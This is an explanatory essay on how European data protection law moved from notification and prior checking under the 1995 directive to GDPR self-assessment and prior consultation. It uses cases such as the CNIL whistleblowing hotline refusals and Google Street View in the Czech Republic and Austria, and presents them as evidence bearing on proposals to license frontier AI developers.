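# What the end of prior checking in European data protection shows about licensing frontier AI models

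## What did European law require before and after 2018?

Prior checking was a procedure in European data protection law under which a regulator examined certain risky uses of personal data before they began. The European Union introduced it in a 1995 directive, which also required organisations to tell the regulator about almost any computerised use of personal data. Both requirements ended in May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. Since then, organisations have mostly assessed the risks of their own plans, and regulators have mostly intervened afterwards, with investigations, orders and fines.

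European law before and after 2018 involves the same two parties, controllers and data protection authorities. A controller is an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, such as a bank, a hospital, a ministry or a shop with a loyalty card. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, and processing covers nearly anything done with it, including collecting, storing, consulting and erasing it. A data protection authority is the independent public regulator that supervises controllers in its country (the legal texts call it the "supervisory authority"). The European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1995) defines a controller in almost the same words as the GDPR, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The organisations that once had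 to notify are therefore broadly the ones that now have to assess themselves. As a directive, the 1995 law required each national government to pass its own law, with some room for choice. The GDPR is a regulation, so it applies directly throughout the Union.

### A scale of advance control

"Checking in advance" can mean several different things. Suppose a school wants to record attendance with a camera that recognises students' faces as they enter the classroom. Privacy International's *Swedish school fined for facial recognition use* reports that a school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, tried this on 22 students for three weeks. A legislature worried about such cameras has roughly five options.

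| Degree of control | What the school must do before it starts | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Obey the law, but tell the authority nothing | The camera runs |
| Notification | File a description of the system | The camera runs |
| Consultation | Submit the plan and wait a set time for advice | The camera runs once the time is up |
| Blocking power | Seek no approval, though the authority may forbid the system | The camera runs |
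| Licence | Apply, and obtain approval | The camera stays off |

The right-hand column matters most. Under a licence, the camera stays off while a slow or understaffed authority decides, and the school has to wait. Under every other arrangement, the camera stays on in the meantime, and any harm from the system falls on the students.

Real laws combine these options. A law can add a blocking power to any of the weaker duties, but that power is of little use before a project starts unless the authority knows about the plan. One purpose of notification is to provide that knowledge. An authority that is told of every plan and can forbid any of them is fairly close to a licensing body. However, it still has to identify the dangerous plan and act in time, whereas a licensing body can wait for the applicant to make its case.

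Sweden's data protection law of May 1973 required a licence for ordinary computerised files on people. CIPIL's *Data Protection Laws and Freedom of Expression* describes it as the first comprehensive data protection law of any state. It was replaced by an act of 1998 that implemented the EU directive. As the law stood in 1989, anyone who kept a file without the required licence faced a fine or up to a year in prison, and normally forfeited the file (Data Inspection Board of Sweden, *The Data Act 1973*, 1973). By the spring of 1979 the Data Inspection Board had received about 20,000 applications and handled 18,000, and it had put 65 per cent of them through a simplified procedure (von Brunken, *User Needs and Confidentiality in Sweden*, 1979).

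### Notification under the 1995 directive

Other governments had also passed data protection laws. *National Data Protection Laws before 1980* (2019) dates the law of the German state of Hesse to 1970 and the French one to 1978. The EU's legislators feared that differences between national laws would obstruct cross-border data flows, so they passed the directive to align those laws. They chose notification as the general rule for advance control.

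Article 18 of the directive required a controller to notify the authority before carrying out any wholly or partly automatic processing. One notification could cover a set of operations that served one purpose or several related purposes, so the school would have filed once for its attendance system rather than once for each photograph. The duty did not cover paper files unless a country chose to include them.

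The filing itself was modest. Article 19 set a minimum list:

- the controller's name and address
- the purpose of the processing
- the groups of people concerned and the kinds of data about them
- the recipients of the data
- any planned transfers to countries outside the Union
- a general description of the security measures, full enough for a first judgement of whether they were adequate

The school would have stated, among other things, that it meant to record attendance and that the system would hold names and facial images of the students in one class. It could start once it had filed. Article 18 did not require the authority to reply or to approve the processing. Recital 48, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, gives the purpose of notification as disclosure, so that the authority could verify that the processing complied with national law.

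Article 21 also required each authority to keep a register of notified operations that anyone could inspect. The register contained everything on the list except the security description. In principle, a parent could have looked up what the school did with her son's facial data.

Countries could simplify or waive notification mainly in two situations. The first was processing unlikely to harm anyone's rights. A government could exempt ordinary payroll files, for example, if it specified in advance the purposes, the data, the people concerned, the recipients and the storage period. The second was when a controller appointed its own data protection official, who had to apply the rules independently inside the organisation and keep an internal register with the same information. This second exemption was an early form of the GDPR's approach, because it let a controller supervise itself instead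 of reporting to the regulator. Narrower exemptions covered registers open to the public and the membership records of churches, parties, trade unions and similar bodies. An exempt controller still had to obey every other rule, and the basic facts about its processing had to be available to anyone who asked.

### Prior checking, the exception

For a small class of cases, Article 20 required examination as well as disclosure. Each country had to determine which operations were likely to present "specific risks" to people's rights and freedoms, and ensure that they were examined before they started. Either the authority examined them after receiving the notification, or the controller's data protection official did, and the official had to consult the authority in cases of doubt. A country could also carry out the check while preparing a law that defined the processing and its safeguards. Article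 20 set no deadlines.

Recital 53 suggests that the drafters had in mind processing that could exclude people from a right, a benefit or a contract, or that involved a specific use of new technologies. Face recognition in a classroom would seem to fit the second description, but the recital let each country specify the risks, so the same system might have needed a check in one country and only a notification in another.

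The drafters expected few such cases. According to recital 54, of all the processing in society, "the amount posing such specific risks should be very limited". For the rest, under recital 52, verification after the fact "must in general be considered a sufficient measure". Before 2018, the directive thus required controllers to give advance notice in almost all cases but to undergo examination in very few, so it was not a general permit system.

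After a prior check, recital 54 allowed the authority to give either an opinion or an authorisation, depending on national law. Prior checking could therefore be a form of consultation or a much stronger licensing requirement, so figures on its use in one country reveal little about another unless we know which regime each country had.

The authorities also had blocking powers. Article 28's examples of effective intervention included orders to block, erase or destroy data and temporary or permanent bans on processing. Article 24 required governments to lay down suitable sanctions but set no amounts, so each country decided its own penalties.

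### What the GDPR put in its place

Recital 89 of the GDPR gives the reasons for ending general notification. The duty had brought administrative and financial burdens, yet it "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". The recital then calls for procedures that concentrate on processing likely to create a high risk because of its nature, scope, context and purposes, with new technologies as a leading example. Recital 53 of the directive had used very similar criteria, but the reform changed who would do most of the examining.

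Under the principle of accountability in Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the controller is now responsible for complying with the basic rules on personal data and must be able to demonstrate that it complies. A controller that has harmed nobody can therefore still be in breach if it cannot show what it did to prevent harm. Article 24 turns the principle into a standing duty to take appropriate measures and review them where necessary.

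Article 30, in Chapter IV of the GDPR, replaced the notification form with an internal record of processing, which controllers must give to the authority on request. The record's contents match the old Article 19 list nearly item for item, and the main addition is time limits for erasure. In the 2016 text, an organisation with fewer than 250 employees can skip the record only if its processing is occasional, is unlikely to create a risk and does not include sensitive data such as health information. The GDPR did not recreate the public register, so the parent who wants to know about the camera has to ask the school.

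Article 35 requires the controller to write its own impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to result in a high risk. The assessment must systematically describe the planned processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out the measures that will address those risks. An assessment is always required for extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly serious decisions about them, large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. Each authority must also publish a list of other kinds of processing that require an assessment. If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the planned safeguards (the residual risk), the controller must consult the authority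 before starting, a step called prior consultation.

The authority's powers back up this self-assessment. Under Article 58 it can demand information, carry out audits, issue warnings and reprimands, order a controller to comply, and limit or ban processing. Article 83 adds fines that apply across the Union. A company that neglects duties such as the impact assessment can be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, and one that breaches the basic principles up to €20 million or 4 per cent, whichever is higher in each case.

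The Swedish regulator applied this system to the school in Skellefteå in August 2019. The school had the parents' consent and presumably considered its trial small. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019) announced a fine of 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) against the municipality, where the maximum for a Swedish public body was 10 million kronor. The authority found that the school had processed sensitive biometric data unlawfully, that consent was not a valid basis because of the imbalance of power between a school and its students, and that the school had neither made an adequate impact assessment nor sought prior consultation.

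The GDPR required the school to contact the authority in advance in this case, and the school did not. A licence requirement would have made the breach easier to see and prove, because the authority would have had to show only that the camera was running without a licence, not that the risk was high or the paperwork inadequate. The school could still have failed to apply for a licence.

### What survived the reform

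In 2018, European law reduced advance checking, which was already limited, but did not end it. Before then, authorities did not have to examine most of what controllers notified. The GDPR abolished general notification and narrowed advance examination to prior consultation, which depends on what the controller's own assessment finds. An authority can still warn a controller about processing that has not yet begun, and multinational groups still need an authority's approval for the internal rules under which they send personal data out of the Union.

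The GDPR even allows licensing in the full sense in some cases. Article 36(5) lets national law require controllers to obtain prior authorisation for processing that serves a task in the public interest, including social protection and public health. Public schooling would plausibly count, so a country could probably require a licence for cameras in its classrooms without any change to the GDPR.

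The GDPR's text may change again. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed their position on amendments to the EU's data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the package, which covers the GDPR, was heading into negotiations between the EU institutions.

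Some people now propose that developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, should need a licence. European data protection is relevant because legislators required notification and some advance examination in a fast-changing area of digital technology for about two decades, then shifted mostly to self-assessment and after-the-fact enforcement. Both systems left records of what controllers filed, what authorities managed to examine and how long they took to act.

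## How did notification and prior checking work in practice?

The fullest account of how the 1995 directive worked in practice comes from the regulators who applied it. The directive created a joint advisory body of the national data protection authorities, the Article 29 Working Party, which surveyed its members twice on notification. Its *Bericht der Artikel-29-Datenschutzgruppe über die Pflicht zur Meldung bei den nationalen Kontrollstellen* (2005) draws on a questionnaire from January 2004, and its *Advice paper on notification* (2011) draws on answers from 25 authorities.

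In both documents, regulators describe their own work. Neither document contains an audited count of notifications, an estimate of how many of the controllers required to file did so, or the size of any backlog. The records from Sweden's older licensing system are slightly better, since its application counts for 1979 suggest that about 2,000 cases were still waiting. The evidence on notification under the directive is mostly what authorities told each other about the forms, plus a few cases with recorded outcomes.

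### What the authorities did with the forms

Notifying cost money in eight of the 25 countries. The Article 29 Working Party found fees from €23.29 to €598.86, which controllers paid once in some countries and every year in others. Fees made up between 1.2 and 100 per cent of the budgets of six authorities. Where authorities gave a figure for yearly fee revenue, it ran from €9,855 to €15,795,000. Raising the larger sum would have taken more than 26,000 payments, even if every payer had paid the highest fee in the survey. This reliance on fees is a reason for some caution about what authorities said in favour of notification, since an authority that pays its staff out of fees would want to keep charging them whether or not the forms protected anyone.

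Authorities most often used the filings for inspections and audits, to contact controllers, and to inform the public. Fifteen of the 25 linked notification to prior checking, so a filing there could lead to an examination, though the Article 29 Working Party did not count how often this happened. In the earlier survey, the Working Party had noted that authorities often used ordinary notifications as a starting point for extra checks, including on processing that may have qualified for prior checking. The forms therefore helped somewhat in finding risky projects, at least when the controller had described the project honestly and someone at the authority had read the description.

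Authorities disagreed about how useful notifications were. In 2011, six told the Article 29 Working Party that all the information in a notification was useful, and four said that none of it was. Authorities generally cared most about the purposes of the processing and the categories of data. Some said the description of security measures was the least useful part, although the directive required it for the authority's benefit. Controllers answered in broad categories, so many authorities had to ask for more information before they could decide anything. Organisations also tended to forget about the form after filing it, until something significant changed or the renewal was due.

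The best argument for notification was that it made companies find out what personal data they held and why, which some had never done before. Authorities in countries with new data protection laws valued this most. In 2005 the overwhelming majority of countries regarded notification, whether to the authority or to an in-house official, as a good thing, and the Article 29 Working Party advised against abolishing it as a general requirement. In the letter that accompanied the second survey, the Article 29 Working Party (2011) reported that a vast majority of its members now wanted notification only for risky processing. The educational effect is plausible, but neither survey measured it, and a company would learn much the same from writing an internal record.

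### The German registers and the Swedish licences

The bluntest verdict on notification was based on German experience and takes up a long passage of the 2005 report. Before the directive, German law required public bodies to report their files to the authorities, which kept registers open to the public. In the private sector, the duty covered only businesses that processed data for others, such as computing services, market researchers and credit agencies.

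The Article 29 Working Party said that about 99 per cent of what these bodies reported was what anyone would have expected of them, though the figure seems more like a practitioner's estimate than a count. Odd entries were usually due to typing errors or misunderstandings, and correcting them took more time than seemed worthwhile. Members of the public consulted the federal register less than once a year, and none of those visits led to a further enquiry or even a mention in a newspaper article. The authorities' own staff, if they used a register at all, rarely went back to it, because they had not found what they were looking for.

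The German registers did not alert authorities to alarming cases. Controllers never reported unlawful or legally doubtful processing, since the law did not oblige them to incriminate themselves. A considerable share of the processing that should have been registered was also missing, and nobody could say whether the gap was 10 per cent, 50 per cent or more. An authority therefore could not conclude from an entry that an organisation was behaving lawfully, or from a missing entry that it was processing no personal data.

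This testimony comes from a country whose authorities had never wanted the registers and had other ways to get the same information. They could demand it from controllers, who were legally required to answer, and they relied heavily on visits to controllers' premises, which they considered the best way to get reliable information and lasting corrections. Elsewhere, some authorities told the Article 29 Working Party in 2011 that people consulted their registers a great deal. But many authorities kept no statistics on this, and those that did could not separate citizens' searches from those of their own staff. In two countries the public had no direct access to the register.

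Sweden's government came to a similar conclusion about a much stricter system. When it proposed the 1998 act that replaced the 1973 licensing law, it argued that the people who sent in their paperwork were probably also the ones who followed the substantive rules most carefully. The authority thus spent its time on the files of conscientious people. According to the Article 29 Working Party, the government also said that notices and licences gave the authority a poor basis for supervision and did not tell individuals which files contained their names. Privacy depended on whether controllers obeyed the rules when they handled data, and sending documents to the authority did little to ensure that they did.

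The Swedish argument rests on an assumption about who applies, which the government does not seem to have tested. The assumption is plausible where there are tens of thousands of controllers and the authority has never heard of most of them. The argument would be weaker in a field with a handful of large, conspicuous applicants. Sweden did not apply the argument to all processing. It exempted as much as it thought the directive allowed, but kept notification compulsory for processing that posed particular risks to privacy.

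### Who examined the risky cases

Every country exempted some processing from notification. In 1997 the French, Dutch and British delegations brought papers on simplification and exemption to the Article 29 Working Party, and the German delegation brought one on in-house data protection officials. By 2005 the exemptions differed so much that a controller might have to notify in one country but not in another. The Dutch exemptions included pupil records, surveillance cameras and rights to burial plots. The British ones included staff administration, accounts and a company's marketing of its own business.

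Italy reversed the rule in June 2003, after several years of experience with notifications and with applications to process sensitive data. Its parliament adopted a code that required notification only for listed kinds of processing. According to the Article 29 Working Party, the list included genetic and biometric data, data on people's location, several uses of health data, the profiling of personality or consumer habits, and databases on creditworthiness. An Italian school with a face-recognition camera like the one in Skellefteå would probably have had to notify, because the camera produced biometric data, but a school with an ordinary attendance file would not. The Italian authority could add to the list as technology developed and could exempt harmless cases. In March 2004 it exempted doctors who handled genetic or biometric data unsystematically and outside shared databases.

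The countries also disagreed about who should examine processing that was risky enough for a prior check. France gave the task to its data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL). Under Article 25 of the French data protection act, a controller needed the CNIL's approval for automatic processing that could exclude people from a right, a service or a contract without any basis in legislation. On the scale of advance control, this was a licence. *CNIL revises authorization on whistleblowing hotlines* (2011), published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, gives the maximum penalty for operating without one as five years in prison and a fine of €300,000, which a court could multiply by five for a company.

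Other countries could leave the examination to the controller's own data protection official. The Article 29 Working Party confirmed in 2005 that some prior checks ended in such an official's opinion, but it did not name the countries. Germany is the most likely, because it had the most developed system of such officials. Every German public body had to appoint one, as did every private organisation with more than four employees processing personal data. Management remained responsible for decisions, but an official who disagreed with the board could ask the authority for help.

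An in-house examiner knows the business and is there every day, but works for the company under examination. The German and Swedish authorities both judged their systems of officials a success, though neither offered a measurement of results. In Sweden, 3,133 people were serving as officials for 5,324 controllers by the end of 2003. The Article 29 Working Party noted in 2011 that some officials were fairly senior, with access to the board, while others were junior staff "with no real influence". A French application ended in a formal decision by a public authority, but an in-house check presumably ended in a document in the company's own files, so an outsider would struggle to find out how many systems the officials had examined or stopped.

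The United Kingdom reportedly had a third design, under which the government could have required designated kinds of risky processing to be assessed before they began, but it never activated this power. The 2005 report lists the British exemptions in some detail but does not mention such a power.

### The French whistleblowing hotlines

France's approval system produced one of the clearest examples of advance control changing what companies did. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to give employees a way to report accounting and auditing abuses anonymously. Mondaq's *New CNIL Guidelines Help Resolve U.S.-EU Data Protection Impasse* explains that the French subsidiaries of two such companies, McDonald's and the battery maker Exide, therefore asked the CNIL to approve their planned reporting schemes.

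The CNIL refused both on 26 May 2005. It objected mainly to anonymity. An employee who did not have to give a name might accuse a colleague out of malice, and the colleague might not learn of the accusation in time to answer it. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the CNIL reasoned that abusive reports might do more damage to a person's reputation and privacy than the hotline was meant to prevent, and that a more open method of reporting would be more legitimate. The CNIL also feared that such hotlines would amount to an organised system of denunciation at work.

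The decisions legally bound only the two applicants, but the CNIL wanted them to have a wider effect and publicised them widely, including in an editorial on its home page. Latham & Watkins' *French Whistleblowers* (2005) warned other corporate groups that their existing hotlines in France might be unlawful. For a few months, a company with an American listing and a French subsidiary had reason to think that it could not comply with both American and French law.

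The CNIL then adopted guidance on what it would accept on 10 November 2005, according to the French law firm Lexing. The employment law firm Littler says companies had to restrict their hotlines to specific kinds of wrongdoing, limit how they handled the reports, and give an accused employee a fair chance to respond. On 8 December the CNIL issued a general authorisation, *Autorisation unique n°AU-004* (2005), which allowed a company to go ahead once it declared that its hotline met the conditions. Brightmine's *France* gives 4 January 2006 as the date of official publication, so it took a little over seven months to get from refusal to a usable set of rules.

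It also had an influence beyond France. The Working Party issued an opinion on internal whistleblowing schemes on 1 February 2006 (the date given in CIPIL's database of Working Party papers). Its title limits it to accounting, auditing, bribery, banking and financial crime, which is close to the scope the CNIL had just authorised.

Two refusals thus led to a common design for hotlines that hundreds of companies were about to install. A fine would probably have taken longer to do this, because the CNIL would first have had to find an operating hotline, investigate it and establish a breach. The refusals were effective partly because American law required the applicants to have a hotline, so they were in a hurry to find out what the CNIL would allow.

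After December 2005, though, the CNIL examined very few hotlines. Between 2005 and the beginning of 2011, no more than 90 companies obtained individual approval, while 1,605 certified their own compliance with the general authorisation, by IAPP's count. About 95 per cent of the permitted hotlines were therefore self-certified. Lexing calls the procedure purely declaratory, since the CNIL carried out no check before it issued the receipt. For most applicants, the statute's prior approval had become a notification in which they promised to comply. They had some reason to keep that promise, because a company that broke the conditions risked criminal penalties.

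A later court case showed that a company could certify its compliance with the general authorisation while running a hotline that went beyond it. On 8 December 2009 France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, ruled against a company whose hotline also took reports about intellectual property, conflicts of interest, insider trading, discrimination and harassment. The authorisation contained an exception for facts that threatened the company's vital interests or an employee's physical or moral integrity. A company could easily have read this exception broadly in good faith, but the court read it narrowly. In October 2010 the CNIL deleted the exception, added anti-competitive practices to the permitted subjects, and gave companies six months to adjust.

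The CNIL could limit the system's burden by writing the conditions once and letting companies apply them. It had looked at real applications first, which probably made the conditions better. But a standard approval only works while the systems it covers are similar, as hotlines mostly were, and while somebody later checks whether the system in operation matches the one declared.

### Street View in the Czech Republic

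The second case is Google Street View, which shows street-level photographs taken from cars. Google launched it in the Czech Republic in October 2009 with pictures it had already taken, then applied to the Czech data protection authority to register further photography. The authority rejected the application in December, according to *Google's Street View will not resume its activities in the Czech Republic* (2010) by EDRi, an association of digital rights groups.

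Google tried again. The Czech Office for Personal Data Protection opened an investigation in April 2010, according to the Associated Press report *Czechs halt Google's 'Street View,' cite privacy* (Janicek, 2010). On 2 September the office decided to refuse a second time, for two reasons. The first was that Google Inc., an American company, had not appointed the representative in the Czech Republic that the law required of controllers outside the EU. The second was that its equipment intruded too far into people's privacy, for instance because the cameras could see more than a person in the street normally would (a camera on a tall mast can look over a garden fence).

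The authority's spokeswoman, Hana Stepankova, told reporters that it was not completely certain that Google was processing the information lawfully. In an ordinary enforcement case, Google could have used that uncertainty as a defence, because a regulator has to establish a breach before it can fine a company or ban its product. Here, the uncertainty kept Google's cars off the road. Czech law called the procedure registration, but it was a form of licensing because the authority could prevent a system from starting by refusing to register it.

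DW's *Picture problems* (2010) reported that the refusal did not affect photographs from before the October 2009 launch, which stayed online. The decision therefore did not help a Czech resident who objected to a picture of her garden if Google had already published it.

Google replied through a lawyer on 17 September 2010 with a submission about its technology. The authority had said it remained open to further talks, and these led to a new notification on 22 April 2011. The Czech Office for Personal Data Protection entered the service in its register on 23 May 2011, as it announced in its *Press release on Google Street View service* (2011). The controller was now Google Ireland, a company with its seat in the EU, so the first objection no longer applied. On the second objection, the authority had explained to Google in detail what it wanted to know about how the service operated, and the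 new notification evidently satisfied it.

The registration came about seventeen months after the first refusal and nearly nine months after the second, but only one month after the final notification. Much of the delay therefore depended on how soon Google submitted an application the authority could accept, not just on how fast the authority worked. Google could not update its Czech pictures for over a year. Whether the gain in privacy was worth that depends on how much people object to the cameras, and nobody appears to have measured either the gain or the harm from the delay.

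### What a declaration leaves out

In May 2010, while the Czech authority was considering the cameras, Google disclosed that its Street View cars had also been recording data from wireless networks as they drove past. CRN's *Czech Republic Halts Google Street View Photo Collection* reports that the company had gathered more than 600 gigabytes, including e-mails and web addresses. Google called the collection inadvertent. The networks had no passwords, as DW notes, but their users had not agreed to have their correspondence recorded.

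Austria's data protection authority kept a register, and Google first registered Street View with it in January 2010 (Lengyel, 2011, *Data Protection Commission Approves Google Street View*). The registration did not reveal the wireless collection, and the authority opened an examination procedure only after the collection became known that spring.

With unlimited time and expertise, the Austrian officials could have responded to the January filing with good questions about the photographs, such as how high the cameras stood, how well the software blurred faces and how long Google kept the original images. But an examiner identifies risks from the description, so a risk from a component that the description omits does not come up. To find the wireless data, someone would have had to inspect the equipment in a car, read its software, or look at what the cars had stored.

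Even an honest applicant might have failed to declare the collection, because if it really was inadvertent, the people who completed the form may not have known about it. A dishonest controller would not volunteer an account of unlawful processing, which is the problem the German authorities described. A declaration may also be accurate when filed but wrong a year later because an engineer has added a function, and the 2011 survey suggests that few controllers thought about their forms in between. Prior checks are especially vulnerable to these problems because they take place before the processing starts, when there may be little to examine except the plan.

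Advance control was still of some use in both countries. The Czech refusal of December 2009 came five months before Google's disclosure. As long as Google complied, its cars were not out taking new photographs in the Czech Republic, so they were not recording wireless traffic there either. A refusal stops the undeclared part of a project along with the declared part, even when the authority does not know the undeclared part exists, while an approval lets both through. An authority's protection against hidden risks therefore depends partly on how often it refuses, and its reasons for refusing may have nothing to do with those risks. The Czech authority's published objections were about a missing representative and intrusive technology such as high cameras.

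In Austria, the procedure gave the authority leverage over Google after the disclosure. The company deleted the wireless data and promised that its cars would collect no more. On 21 April 2011, the authority published its decision to allow registration, with conditions. Hunton's *Austrian DPA Gives Green Light Subject to Conditions* reports that Google had agreed to blur faces and number plates and to tell people about their right to object to certain images. The authority also required it to blur a person's whole body in sensitive places, such as outside churches, hospitals, prisons and women's shelters. These conditions again dealt with photographs, which the officials could assess from the application. To verify Google's promise about the wireless data, they would have needed to examine the cars.

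## Why did the EU abolish general notification?

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, knew about the complaints against notification fifteen years before the duty ended. In its first report on the directive, in May 2003, it agreed with businesses that the requirements should be simpler and more similar across countries. It thought governments could achieve most of this under the existing directive by making fuller use of the exemptions for low-risk processing and for controllers with their own data protection official.

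The European Commission was also worried about enforcement. Its *Impact Assessment* (2012) notes that the 2003 report found that authorities lacked resources and tended not to prioritise enforcement. It adds that little had improved since. Several authorities, including the Danish, Polish and Swedish ones, still could not impose fines, and the Belgian authority could not order a controller to stop processing.

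The idea of accountability came largely from the authorities. In opinions of 2009 and 2010, the Article 29 Working Party asked the EU to write it into law. In 2011, the Working Party explained that an organisation can demonstrate compliance only if it keeps an inventory of its processing. If every organisation had such an inventory, the authorities would only have to decide which parts they needed to see, and when. They therefore treated accountability as a complement to notification, at least for risky processing.

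### What the authorities asked for in 2011

The Commission asked the authorities how to simplify notification while still protecting people. The Article 29 Working Party answered that the duty to notify should continue for a list of risky kinds of processing. Most of its suggested entries came from the Italian authority and resembled Italy's own list. The Working Party wanted the European list to be in a separate legal instrument below the main law, so it would be easier to extend as technology changed.

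The filings would also have been more informative than the old forms, because controllers would have sent evidence of how they protected people, such as their internal policies and the results of any privacy impact assessment. As a general rule, they would have filed before they started processing data "or as soon as possible" afterwards. Allowing late filing would have left a fairly large loophole in a system of advance control.

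The authorities wanted to be free to ask for more information, carry out a prior check, plan an audit, or "even to do nothing with the information". Without that discretion, an authority would have to examine every filing and could easily build up a backlog. The authorities also differed greatly in size. The drawback is that a filing would have shown only that the authority could have looked at a project, not that it had.

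The authorities were much less attached to the rest of the old system. The Article 29 Working Party concluded that a public register was no longer a good way for people to learn what happened to their data, and that organisations should tell them directly. Most authorities opposed even a basic compulsory register of controllers where none existed, although some wanted one so that they would know whom they regulated. The authorities also feared that organisations not on the list would assume they could be less careful, which was one reason to make accountability a duty for every organisation.

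### How the Commission reached €130 million

In the assessment accompanying its January 2012 proposal for the GDPR, the European Commission considered keeping notification with a single online form for the whole EU, replacing it with a shorter registration, or abolishing it. It chose to abolish notification but keep prior checks for risky processing. It estimated that notification cost businesses about €130 million a year.

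The calculation has two inputs. The authorities' annual reports recorded 552,840 new notifications in 2009. Five countries, including Germany and Spain, had not supplied figures, so the Commission rounded the total up to 650,000. It then assumed that each notification took four hours of clerical work at €50 an hour:

650,000 notifications × €200 = €130 million

The four-hour figure came mainly from what the Dutch and Luxembourg authorities reported about their own forms. A consultation of 383 small and medium-sized companies only weakly supports it. Of the 82 that estimated their cost, 32 put it below €100 and 24 above €500. Thirty per cent of all respondents called notification bureaucratic, but only about 10 per cent called it difficult.

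The estimate leaves out the fees that some authorities charged, the authorities' own time, and any legal advice, which could be a large expense. In one of the European Commission's own examples, a retail chain with shops in 15 countries has to notify in ten of them. It pays a lawyer €1,000 per country and a total of €2,475 in fees, which comes to €12,475. At €200 a notification, the same ten filings would have cost €2,000. The Commission counted the legal work of adapting to several national laws separately, as a cost of fragmentation. Filings by public bodies may also have inflated the estimate. It is supposed to cover only private companies, but the authorities' totals probably included these filings, and the Commission does not mention subtracting them.

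The European Commission's internal reviewers, the Impact Assessment Board, saw a draft of the impact assessment in September 2011. In its opinion, *Impact Assessment on Reform of Personal Data Protection in the EU* (2011), the Board asked for a clear and robust basis for the estimates and a better account of how abolition would affect everyone concerned, including the authorities. The Commission revised its calculations for the published version. It also acknowledged that some authorities would lose an important source of income and that some might find it harder to keep an overview of who was processing what data, but it considered these drawbacks limited.

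Even if the true cost of notification was several times €130 million, it was a small part of the case for reform. The European Commission estimated the directive's total administrative burden at €5.3 billion a year and attributed €2.9 billion of this to differences between national laws. It described notification as a vivid example of those differences, but "by far not the most important one" economically.

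The replacement was also more expensive. The Commission estimated that the new duty to demonstrate compliance would cost about €580 million a year, with some 8.8 million companies each spending €200 every three years. Impact assessments would add to that, costing between €14,000 and €149,000 each in the Commission's three worked examples. The Commission gave no total for these assessments, but the British government expected them to cost the UK about £80 million a year (roughly €100 million at the time), according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *UK Concerned About Economic Impact of European Data Protection Reform Proposals* (2012). That government was arguing against the proposal, so its figure may be an overestimate.

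Companies could expect to save money overall because one law would replace many national ones, but replacing notification with accountability would on its own have increased their paperwork costs. The European Commission put the net saving at €2.3 billion a year in the main text of its report and €1.56 billion in an annex. The figures seem to differ because the Commission counted the one-off cost of writing clearer information for the public in full in the annex but spread it over five years in the main text.

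### How the trigger for consultation changed

The same annex contains a rare count of prior checks. Countries reported about 15,000 for 2009, or roughly one for every 37 new notifications. The European Commission rounded this up to 16,000 and estimated that each cost €700, for a total of about €11 million. The checks probably varied in thoroughness, because national procedures differed so much. Still, authorities were receiving thousands of risky projects each year before they began, and the negotiators had to decide how many authorities would continue to receive in advance.

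Article 34 of the Commission's proposal required a controller to consult the authority before starting if the controller's own impact assessment indicated a high degree of specific risk, or if the processing appeared on a list of risky operations that the authority had drawn up and published. The second condition was close to what the authorities had requested in 2011. If the authority thought the plan would break the law, it had to prohibit the processing and propose remedies. The article also required authorisation for certain transfers of data outside the EU.

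The authorities broadly welcomed the proposal. In its *Opinion 01/2012 on the data protection reform proposals* (2012), the Article 29 Working Party asked for impact assessments in more cases, including some small-scale uses of sensitive data. It also wanted authorities to choose whether to propose remedies. It doubted that anyone had properly recognised what the authorities' new duties would cost, and called for an independent study.

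The legal news service Out-Law reported that Britain's Ministry of Justice considered a requirement to seek prior authorisation disproportionate. Many of those who responded to the ministry said that waiting for approval of outsourcing contracts would be very onerous, and some predicted that requests would overwhelm the regulators.

General notification had few defenders by then. According to the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 08/2012 providing further input on the data protection reform discussions* (2012), Parliament's lead negotiators made a list in June 2012 of nine subjects that needed more debate, and the end of notification was not among them. In July, ministers discussed whether formal duties should depend more on factors such as the risk of the processing, the size of the controller and the number of people affected.

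Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then changed Article 34 in different ways. Parliament's text of March 2014 kept a list of operations that required consultation but had a joint board of the authorities write it. A controller with a data protection officer could consult that officer instead of the authority. The Council's text of June 2015 removed the list as a ground for consultation and left only the controller's own assessment. The final law, adopted in April 2016, follows the Council on this point.

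| Text | What brings a project to the authority in advance | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Directive, 1995 | National law classes the processing as risky | Examines it, unless an in-house official or the legislature does |
| Authorities' advice, 2011 | The processing is on a European list | Decides whether to examine it |
| Commission's proposal, 2012 | The processing is on the authority's list, or the controller's assessment indicates a high degree of risk | Prohibits it if it would break the law |
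| GDPR, 2016 | The controller's assessment finds a high risk that its safeguards do not sufficiently reduce | Advises in writing if it would break the law, and may use its other powers |

The final Article 36 is slightly ambiguous. It requires consultation where the assessment indicates that processing would result in a high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. Read alone, this could cover every project that would be high-risk without safeguards, even if the controller has planned good ones. Recital 84 supports a narrower reading, in which the duty applies only when the controller cannot reduce the high risk by appropriate measures, given the available technology and the cost.

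The authorities still keep lists, but these now determine only when a controller must write an impact assessment. The controller does not have to send the assessment to anyone unless the residual risk is high.

Suppose an authority has put face recognition of children on its list, and a school plans to record attendance with a face-recognition camera. Under the Commission's proposal, the school would have had to consult the authority however safe it thought the camera was. Under the GDPR, the school first writes its own assessment. If it promises to delete the images every evening and to offer a paper register to families who object, it might conclude in good faith that the remaining risk is modest. It can then use the camera without contacting the authority.

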